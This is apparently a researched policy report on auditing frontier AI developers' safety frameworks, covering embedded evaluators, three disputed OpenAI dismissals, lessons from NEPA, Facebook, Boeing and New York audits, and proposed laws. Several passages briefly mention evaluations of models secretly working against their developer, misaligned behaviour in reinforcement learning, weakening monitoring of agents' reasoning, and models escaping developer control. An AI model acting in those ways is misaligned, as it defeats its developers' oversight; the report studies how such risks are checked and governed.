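| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, after redaction of confidential material |
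| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Its findings, after redaction of confidential material |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

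OpenAI gives outside assessors much less access than an employee has. Apollo has six people at the company for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

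As thezvi notes, none of this work checks whether developers follow their own procedures. The closest is a second visit that OpenAI and Transluce intend for early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions. METR's position at Anthropic is more promising because its remit includes the company's practices, and Anthropic says embedded evaluators can verify whether a company is keeping its safety commitments. If METR chose to examine whether Anthropic had followed its own policy, it could publish the answer without asking Anthropic's permission. Anthropic has made no such promise that its annual procedural review will be published.

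### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that examined it.

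Both men said OpenAI had linked their dismissal to their contact with outsiders. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that he was told the reason only verbally, and that it was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In the same post he wrote that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

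Wang described a different reason, writing that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, includes her account and the others'.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It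 did not specify the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot decently publish, and the three have an obvious interest in their own version. But OpenAI's other staff face the same practical problem under either account. They know that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR lost that job, and that he says OpenAI told him it was because of how he talked to METR, but they don't know which conversation OpenAI objected to.

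Balesni wrote that former colleagues told him they were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes his account of the case. In a letter to the company's board members and safety committees, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are." A research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

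### Why a checker needs talkative staff

Tarn's approval emails will not show that the sales team pressured the head of testing, but an employee could tell a reviewer about it in a few minutes. Von Arx told NPR that interviews with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

Suppose four people at Tarn know that managers cancelled the outside testing, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to a reviewer who interviews them. The reviewer then has a 76% chance of hearing about it from at least one of them. If a recent dismissal cuts each person's chance to 10%, the reviewer's chance drops to 34%. If Tarn also lets the reviewer meet only one of the four, the reviewer's chance drops to 10%. The first two figures assume that each person decides independently. Frightened people tend to keep quiet together, so the fall could be steeper. All this can happen without Tarn destroying a document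 or telling a lie, and even if the dismissal was fair.

Under the rules Apollo accepted at OpenAI, OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's staff may speak to. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. These rules protect approved employees, since nobody can later call their meetings improper, but they also mean that OpenAI finds out which other employees came forward.

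Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There is a fair argument for this rule, because staff can be mistaken and an evaluator should not print rumours. But an employee's word is most valuable when no record supports it, and in those cases OpenAI can keep the fact from the public by declining to confirm it.

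By contrast, Anthropic encourages its staff, at least on paper, to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Whether Anthropic's employees talk freely will probably depend on what happens to the first one who tells METR something that embarrasses the company.

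### Who should choose and pay?

Developers have a serious case for choosing their own checkers. They hold information that thieves or hostile states want, and they will show more of it to people they trust. METR had desks at Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's essay, with no law requiring it, while the first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. Even with a legal right of access, an auditor whom the developer distrusts might spend months arguing about each document.

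Expertise is also a good reason not to assign checkers at random, but it matters more for some checks than others. Random assignment works best when auditors are interchangeable, as they roughly are for measuring smoke. METR, Apollo and SecureBio have different specialities, so a lottery among them could send a biosecurity expert to assess a model's tendency to deceive. The argument is weaker for compliance reviews, because many firms can check whether a test report predates a launch. A public body could assign one of them at random and let it call on specialists for the hard parts.

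Letting a company choose its reviewer also weakens the review in a way that can't be seen in the contract, because the company could have picked somebody else. A reviewer's public reputation limits this problem. METR would be much less useful to Anthropic if readers stopped believing its reports, so it has a reason to be candid that Gujarat's auditors may not have had. Reputation offers the least protection when a little-known firm writes a confidential report, which current voluntary policies allow.

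Payment can be separated from choice. Developers could pay into a common fund, which would then pay whichever qualified reviewer each developer picks. New York's law already makes large developers help pay for the state's own scheme. If a thorough continuing audit cost $5 million a year, which fits the rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues, auditing all twelve companies that had published a framework by the end of 2025 would cost $60 million a year. That is less than a third of what Anthropic alone says it expects to invest per year on average. A fund would stop developers from bargaining over the fee, but reviewers would still fear losing a client, because the developer could choose somebody else the next year.

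A public body would have problems too. It could be slow, short of staff or subject to political pressure, and an evaluator that depends on a government for its income may hesitate to say what that government doesn't want to hear. There is no sign of such a body in Washington. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and the accord he signed with them leaves each company to find its own auditor.

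The back-check could spread without any of this, since it can be used no matter who hired the first reviewer. After Tarn's reviewer finishes, a second one could pick three releases at random and ask for the testers' access logs. If the logs contradicted the report, the first reviewer would have to explain why. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show how well back-checks work alone. They would also catch false statements only about things that somebody recorded.

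## When have procedural checks worked or failed in other industries?

Outsiders have checked procedures in other industries for much longer than in AI, and their powers have varied widely. American judges have delayed a railway because a report left something out, but the accountants who assessed Facebook's privacy controls could not stop the company from doing anything.

### Environmental review in the United States

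The longest record comes from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970. It requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they build, fund or approve it. If the effects will be significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement. It publishes a draft, invites comments, compares the project with alternatives and issues a final version before deciding. Opponents can then sue, and a judge checks whether the agency did this properly.

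The U.S. Supreme Court set limits on that check in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service planned to allow a ski resort on Sandy Butte, an unspoiled mountain in Washington State. Its study predicted that populations of 31 of the 75 native species it considered would fall. The study also listed steps that might protect the air and a herd of mule deer, but only the county or the state could take many of them. An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a full plan for reducing the harm before it could issue a permit.

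The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if the entire mule deer herd would be lost, as long as it had followed the required process. NEPA forbids only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

The justices still thought the process was "almost certain" to affect decisions, because officials and the public would learn about the harm before officials committed money. In this case, the county and state would know about the coming wood smoke in time to plan for it.

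NEPA has force because judges can act when an agency breaches it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, a judge can send a decision back to the agency, cancel it or forbid work on the project, and courts have described cancellation as the "ordinary" remedy. If an agency skipped a step, a court could therefore stop the project until the agency completed that step, even if the project broke no pollution limit.

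How often opponents sue over NEPA reviews depends on which reviews one counts. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) examined 1,499 federal court opinions from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that about one decision in 450 was litigated. But about 95% of NEPA reviews are brief exemptions for minor actions, and large projects face lawsuits far more often. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) found that 28% of 355 major projects faced lawsuits before development. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* looked at renewable energy projects that needed a full impact statement and found that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects were challenged.

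Opponents who sue under NEPA usually lose. Ruple and Race cite a study in which environmental groups won 35% of their NEPA cases in district courts and 27% on appeal. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover*, an analysis of more than 1,400 cases, found that 26% of rulings identified a legal flaw and required the agency to revise or redo its analysis. The median project spent a year and seven months in court, and 7% spent more than six years there. The institute favours permitting reform. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) objects that the institute's data omit lawsuits without a reported decision and every project that nobody challenged. The figures therefore describe projects that went before a judge, and probably exaggerate the delay for a typical project.

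The Smokey Project, one of the institute's cases, shows how such a hold begins and ends. The Forest Service planned to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of Californian forest to reduce wildfire risk. An environmental group sued in 2013 on behalf of the northern spotted owl, a threatened species. In February 2017 a judge agreed that the agency had not looked hard enough at the owl's habitat or at alternatives, and halted the project. The judge lifted the order 13 months later, in March 2018, after the agency supplied more information and a better explanation. In 2020, before the work had begun in earnest, the largest fire in California's history burned the whole site. The institute concedes that nobody can tell how much the thinning would have helped.

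NEPA also affects agencies that nobody has sued yet. Ruple and Race found that opponents sued at a higher rate when agencies spent less time on their analysis, which gives officials a reason to be thorough. The Supreme Court has complained about this incentive, saying that fear of lawsuits makes agencies take longer and write longer statements.

That complaint appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but it did not fully analyse the extra oil drilling at one end or the extra refining at the other. An appeals court cancelled the approval in 2023 for that reason, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

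Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". He told judges to defer to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail, as long as those choices fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. He also weakened the consequence of a breach by ruling that a judge need not cancel an approval because of a deficient environmental statement unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have rejected the project after a proper review.

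Some lawyers read the decision more narrowly. Jessica Wentz's Columbia Law School commentary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), points out that the board had no authority over drilling or refining. The three liberal justices reached the same result without the majority's special deference to the agency. Wentz argues that courts can still overturn an agency's decision if it missed something major or acted in bad faith.

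The early results favour agencies. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reports that agencies won outright in 11 of the 12 federal appeals decided in 2025 after the ruling. Its totals for the whole year imply that agencies won 11 of the 19 decided before it. These numbers are small, the cases differ, and Wagner worked on the railway's side of the Supreme Court case. Courts had also begun to leave flawed approvals in place before the ruling. In three appeals about remedies from early 2025, no court cancelled the underlying action, in one case because doing so would have severely disrupted large energy projects.

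NEPA gives the best evidence that a purely procedural check can stop a project. The litigation figures do not show whether the projects that followed did less environmental damage.

### Plans that companies write for themselves

A safety framework more closely resembles management-based regulation, which requires a company to analyse its own risks and write its own plan for reducing them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, contrast this with the two usual approaches, in which a regulator prescribes a particular technology or sets a limit on the result. Their cases came from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. A food processor, for example, must identify the points in its production where contamination could occur and decide how to control each one.

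Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation suits industries in which companies differ too much for one technology to fit them all and regulators cannot easily measure the result. AI development fits both conditions. But under this approach regulators must intervene at several stages of a company's work, and what counts as "good management" is often unclear. Coglianese and Starobin (2020) add in *Management-Based Regulation* that the flexibility of this approach can let companies achieve the intended result more cheaply.

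The best-measured example is a group of pollution laws in 14 American states that required manufacturing plants to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals. The Massachusetts law, one of the best known, required plants to write a plan but not to carry it out. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants under such laws with plants in other states and found that the laws cut toxic releases by nearly 30%, but that the effect lasted only about six years after a state adopted its law.

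That is a large effect for laws that let plants set their own goals. One likely reason is that planning made managers look for waste they had never examined, and some of the resulting changes saved money. The effect may have faded because plants ran out of cheap improvements or because planning became routine. The study can't fully separate the laws' effect from that of other differences between the states, and plants reported their own releases. Still, it is the strongest evidence for requiring companies to write their own procedures. It also suggests that the first years of AI frameworks may look better than the later ones.

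Bennear could measure the effect because American plants already reported how many pounds of each listed chemical they released. Her measure did not depend on the plants' plans, so writing an unambitious plan could not make a plant's releases look smaller.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks the platform's compliance with many duties, from handling users' complaints to assessing risks to children and elections. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The overall verdict can be positive, positive with comments or negative.

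A platform that receives a poor verdict must respond, but the verdict doesn't require it to stop anything. It has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. The European Commission can use the audit in its own enforcement, which can lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

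Platforms published the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2024. Some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating at the same platform, which the Act allows if the report explains why. Their caution is understandable, since the regulator might soon contradict them, but it meant that readers learned least about the most disputed duties. Auditors also struggled with duties that have no agreed test. For example, the Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, but doesn't settle how an auditor should judge whether a platform protects teenagers effectively.

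In their replies, the platforms tended to promise clearer terms, fuller records and better-documented processes. These are their own accounts of what they changed, and no study appears to have measured whether users became safer. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. The case did not originate in an audit. The Commission opened it in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, before any platform had published an audit.

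### Outside assessments of Facebook's privacy programme

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The FTC's order required it to set up a privacy programme suited to its size and activities. Every two years for 20 years, an independent professional chosen by Facebook and approved by the FTC had to assess the programme. The assessor had to describe the company's controls, explain why they were appropriate and certify whether they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance". Facebook had to send the FTC the first assessment, but later ones only on request.

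The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments. Its report on the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's controls were operating effectively. In December 2015, during that period, Facebook learned from press reports that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. About 270,000 people had installed the app, but it also collected data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that the data of up to 87 million people might have been shared. The redacted version of PwC's report that became public in 2018 contains no warning about the data sharing.

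PwC may have done what the FTC's order required when it assessed Facebook. An assessor could test whether Facebook followed the controls it had described, such as having a policy for app developers, without finding out what developers later did with the data. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that these assessments relied too heavily on the company's own claims about its practices.

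Press reports, rather than the assessments, prompted the FTC to act. Newspapers published a former Cambridge Analytica employee's account in March 2018, the FTC investigated, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating the 2012 order. The new order addressed several weaknesses in the assessments. The assessor must now gather evidence independently and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The assessor reports every quarter to a privacy committee of the board, and the FTC can remove the assessor. Facebook must also review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before introducing it.

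### Boeing staff who acted for the regulator

Unlike AI developers, aircraft manufacturers need permission to sell a new model. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must first certify that the aircraft meets detailed safety regulations. Because the FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, it authorises manufacturers' employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees while it was developing the 737 MAX.

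The MAX had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command, based on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

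The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the 737 MAX's MCAS software to assess Boeing's proposals independently. Information about MCAS was scattered across documents, some of which described an earlier, weaker version. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA. A US House committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX (2020) cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees reported such pressure. The report also found that in 2013 Boeing employees had discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training.

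When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing's own staff had better access than an outside auditor could expect, and the FAA could refuse the certificate. The check failed because the staff worked for Boeing and the FAA lacked the information they had. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, a flight-control system on the plane. The FAA group they deceived was responsible for training requirements.

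The FAA grounded the MAX from March 2019 to November 2020, after many other countries had done so. Congress then required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and strengthened their protection from company interference. Congress still allowed this delegation, and there is a reasonable case for it. The MAX failure alone does not show that delegation usually makes aircraft less safe, and American airlines went from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash while the FAA relied heavily on manufacturers' staff.

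### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a recent bias audit to use certain software in hiring and promotion. Under the city's Local Law 144, an independent auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the software.

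The calculation is exact, but no ratio counts as a failure. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software, although the figure might help a rejected candidate sue under discrimination law. The audit requirement also covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, so an employer whose managers give the software's score no more weight than other factors may not need an audit.

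For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, or may have had an audit and kept it private for fear of lawsuits. An outsider can't tell these employers apart, because the law requires nothing from an employer that considers itself exempt. The paper calls this "null compliance".

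The city's enforcement has revealed little more. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and the city relied mainly on complaints, which candidates are unlikely to make about software they don't know exists. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases at the same companies.

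### Comparing the cases

| Case | How precise was the rule? | Who checked, and with what access? | What followed a failure? | Could the checked party redefine the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA | Clear steps, but no fixed depth of study | Judges, using the agency's record | Often the loss of the approval, though less so since 2025 | It could not change the law, but it had wide discretion over what to study |
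| State pollution laws | Clear duty to plan, with goals left to the plant | State officials, with separate data on releases | Usually nothing if a plant missed its own goals | Yes, within the planning rules |
| Digital Services Act | Many duties, some very broad | An auditor the platform paid, with a legal right of access | A written response within a month | Partly, through its reading of the broad duties |
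| Facebook's 2012 order | A "reasonable" privacy programme | An assessor Facebook chose, relying heavily on management | Nothing automatic | Yes, it designed its own controls |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Detailed technical regulations | Boeing employees with full access, and an FAA that saw too little | No certificate, so no sales | Partly, through how it described the software |
| New York hiring law | An exact calculation, with a vague scope | An auditor the employer or its supplier hired | A ban on using the software, rarely enforced | Yes, by deciding that its software was exempt |

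Precise requirements clearly help, and AI developers could write them for many steps. Judges without expertise in owls can tell that an agency never considered an alternative, and a reviewer could count Tarn's 14 days of outside testing just as easily. But New York's law shows that a precise test achieves little if the company decides when it applies. The same problem arose when xAI argued that its limit on lying did not cover a coding model. An AI framework therefore needs to specify the models and uses it covers as exactly as it specifies what staff must do.

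Checks on AI developers also need both independence and access. Boeing's checkers had access without independence, and Facebook's assessor was formally independent but relied on what managers told it. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closer to combining the two, although it is voluntary and Anthropic chose METR. NEPA addresses the problem differently, by requiring an agency to publish its analysis before it acts, so that opponents with their own experts can look for mistakes and challenge them in court. AI developers publish much less about individual decisions, and often do so at launch. Rivals and campaign groups can complain publicly, as the Midas Project does, but they cannot sue under the state laws on safety frameworks.

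An automatic consequence is much harder to transfer to AI. A court can stop a railway and the FAA can ground an aircraft because railways and aircraft need official permission. Frontier developers don't need permission to release a model in the United States or the EU, so there is no approval for a reviewer's finding to cancel. Court delays would also matter more for AI models. The median time in court is a year and seven months, which is short for a railway that will run for decades, but developers often replace a model within months. Holding a release for that long could amount to a ban, and a lawsuit filed after the release might end after customers had moved on to the next model.

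Even if releases could be stopped, the standard in *Seven County* would excuse many skipped steps. Suppose a court asked whether Tarn might have withheld its model if it had given the outside testers their 14 days. Tarn's executives had already promised the model to a customer, so they would say they would have released it anyway. The court would need some idea of what the test would have found, but nobody would know because Tarn cancelled it. A rule that blocks the release until the test is complete avoids that question, but it will sometimes hold up a harmless model over a minor lapse, the kind of delay NEPA's critics complain about.

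AI developers have more freedom to change the procedures they are checked against than anyone in these cases. Federal agencies cannot repeal NEPA, and Boeing couldn't rewrite the FAA's regulations, although it could influence how the FAA understood its software. Frontier developers can rewrite their own frameworks, often with little consequence. The plants in Bennear's study had the most similar freedom, and they did cut their pollution for a time. But outsiders could track that pollution regardless of what the plants' plans contained. AI has no comparable measure of the harm that a developer's precautions prevented. Incident reports provide part of one, but they cover only failures that someone noticed, and they may not show the risk of a rare catastrophe before it happens.

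## What would make a failed check stop a release?

Frontier developers don't need official approval to release a model, so a failed check can stop a release only through some other mechanism. A developer could adopt some of these mechanisms alone, while others need a law, a customer or an insurer.

Tarn's cancelled testing shows how the designs differ. In the earlier cost model, waiting 14 days for the outside testers costs Tarn $28 million, a breach that someone finds and acts on costs $51 million, and amending the rule costs $5 million.

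### Holds, attestations and notice periods

A hold blocks a release until named controls pass. At Tarn, a hold would keep public access off until a reviewer had seen 14 days of entries in the testers' access logs. The reviewer would check before every launch instead of once a year, and a missing test would block the launch without anyone having to decide that it mattered. In the model, a hold raises *p*, the chance that someone finds a breach and acts on it. If *p* reaches 1, launching without the test costs $51 million, and Tarn does better to wait.

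If the chief executive can lift the hold, the release again needs only her signature. A stricter rule would let only the board grant a waiver, in writing, and would make Tarn publish it. A slow reviewer is also a problem, because waiting costs Tarn $2 million a day. If the reviewer takes 12 days after the testers finish, the total reaches $52 million, slightly more than the cost of launching in breach.

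An attestation is a statement, signed by an outsider before the release, that particular steps took place. It can block a release only if a law or contract makes the release depend on it, but anyone can see whether it has been signed. The signer also takes a risk. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after signing off on Enron's books.

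An attestation mainly raises *R*, the losses that customers, investors and courts impose, because a buyer can refuse a model that lacks one and a plaintiff can use a false one as evidence. How much it raises *p*, the chance that a breach is noticed, depends on how thoroughly the signer checks the records. A signer who sampled records as thinly as Tarn's safety-case reviewer would have a 45% chance of noticing the cancelled test, so the expected cost of a breach would be about $23 million. *R* would then have to rise from $50 million to about $61 million before Tarn preferred to wait.

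With a notice period, Tarn could still change its 14-day rule, but the new text would take effect only after it had been public for, say, 30 days. This would raise *A*, the cost of amending, from $5 million to $65 million, because Tarn would have to hold the model for those 30 days before releasing it under the weaker rule. Even a 12-day notice period would make amending more expensive than running the test.

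| Design | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of breach | Cost of amending | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*p* = 0.5) | $28m | $25.5m | $5m | Amend |
| Hold (*p* = 1) | $28m | $51m | $5m | Amend |
| Attestation from thin sampling (*p* = 0.45, *R* unchanged) | $28m | $23m | $5m | Amend |
| 30-day notice period (*p* = 0.5) | $28m | $25.5m | $65m | Release in breach |
| Hold and 30-day notice period | $28m | $51m | $65m | Wait |

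Tarn waits only when it faces both a hold on releases after a failed check and a notice period for rule changes. It rewrites the rule if it faces only the hold, and quietly breaks the rule if it faces only the notice period.

Even then, a developer that plans ahead can get around the notice period. If Tarn expects a tight launch in June, it can announce the weaker rule in April and the notice period will barely constrain it, though the public would at least have two months to object. Tarn could also reinterpret a loose word without changing the text, which no notice period covers. To avoid delaying improvements, the notice period should apply only to changes that weaken a commitment, so someone other than Tarn has to decide which changes those are. Zhu found that developers often fail to identify clearly what they have changed, which suggests that their own labels would not be enough.

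### Terms that someone else sets

A minimum standard limits what a developer can write in its framework. If a regulator required 14 days of outside testing, Tarn could not amend its framework to promise less, and *A* would in effect become infinite. A standard that only lists the subjects a framework must cover, as California's law does, has no such effect, because Tarn could cover outside testing by promising two days of it. But a regulator setting an exact standard can choose the wrong number, much as Anthropic did with some of the testing rules in its first policy, and may be slower to correct it.

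Under prior approval, a public body must agree before a model is released, as the Federal Aviation Administration must for a new aircraft. A developer that released without approval would be openly breaking the law. A government test can be compulsory without giving the government this power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, must evaluate each model before release. The evaluators cannot block the release, and if they miss a deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. The institute concludes that such a gate constrains developers only in proportion to the agency's capacity. Removing the deadline would give the agency more power, but would also let an understaffed office delay a harmless model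 indefinitely.

Liability and insurance terms raise *R* but leave the decision with the developer. A statute could make courts presume negligence if a developer released a model after a failed check, or an insurer could refuse to cover the release. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buying AI require frontier companies to have explicit insurance for AI-related risks. An insurer could then require a clean review before writing the policy, although Brundage and colleagues don't propose tying insurance to reviews so directly. These terms are weakest against the worst outcomes because a developer can lose no more than it owns. Once damages exceed that amount, a larger catastrophe costs it nothing extra.

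### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The most developed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed its audit requirement in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supports parts of the bill and had never before backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

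The bill separates whether a developer follows its framework from whether that framework is adequate. Every year, a large frontier developer (one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years) would hire an independent auditor to check whether it had "substantially complied" with its framework. The auditor would get access to records, staff and systems. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The lead auditor would sign the report, and the developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

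The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also hire a licensed independent verification organization. It would assess at least once every six months whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk.

A failed compliance audit would not hold a release. The auditor signs after the year under review, so the audit can't serve as the attestation that Tarn's customers could ask for before launch. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million per violation and an injunction ordering the developer to comply. If officials learned of a cancelled test before launch, an injunction could in effect hold the release, but an annual audit will usually come too late for that.

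The fine could still be much larger than California's, because each day that a violation continues counts separately. If an auditor reported Tarn's missing test 200 days after the release, and a court decided that the violation lasted until the testers got their 14 days, the maximum fine would be $200 million. If Tarn could not amend, it would wait once the chance of discovery and action reached about 11%, compared with 55% under a $1 million fine. Tarn's lawyers would argue that the violation ended on launch day, and the text is unclear on this.

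A developer could still get out of a failed check more easily by amending its framework. If the change were material, the developer would have to publish a justification within 30 days after making it. Tarn could amend its framework on Monday to shorten testing, launch on Tuesday and publish its justification the following month. Another part of the bill might prevent this. It requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. These must address how developers use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but the Under Secretary would decide whether to include a minimum number of days for testing.

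Only one provision in the bill would itself block a release. It would bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current registration and a paid fee. The penalty for violating it is $10,000 a day, half a percent of what each day of delay costs Tarn.

The strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable with a fresh finding. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, five times what Tarn would gain by launching, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. Because the Secretary would be judging the danger of the model, a developer could receive an order even if its paperwork were perfect, and a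 skipped test alone would not justify one.

The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on frontier AI transparency, outside audits or incident reports, including any rule that makes a certification or attestation a condition of release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target of this ban.

That version may not survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an outline Trahan released on 19 November would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes and that she may go ahead without him. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and bills that haven't passed by then will have to start again.

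### Other proposals

None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, as Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would pay registered evaluators, who would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

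Anthropic has a particular reason to want a judge involved, since the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The Institute for Law and AI has separately criticised the government for improvising against an AI company without due process, using legal powers not designed for frontier AI. A defined power to stop a release could therefore protect developers as well as the public.

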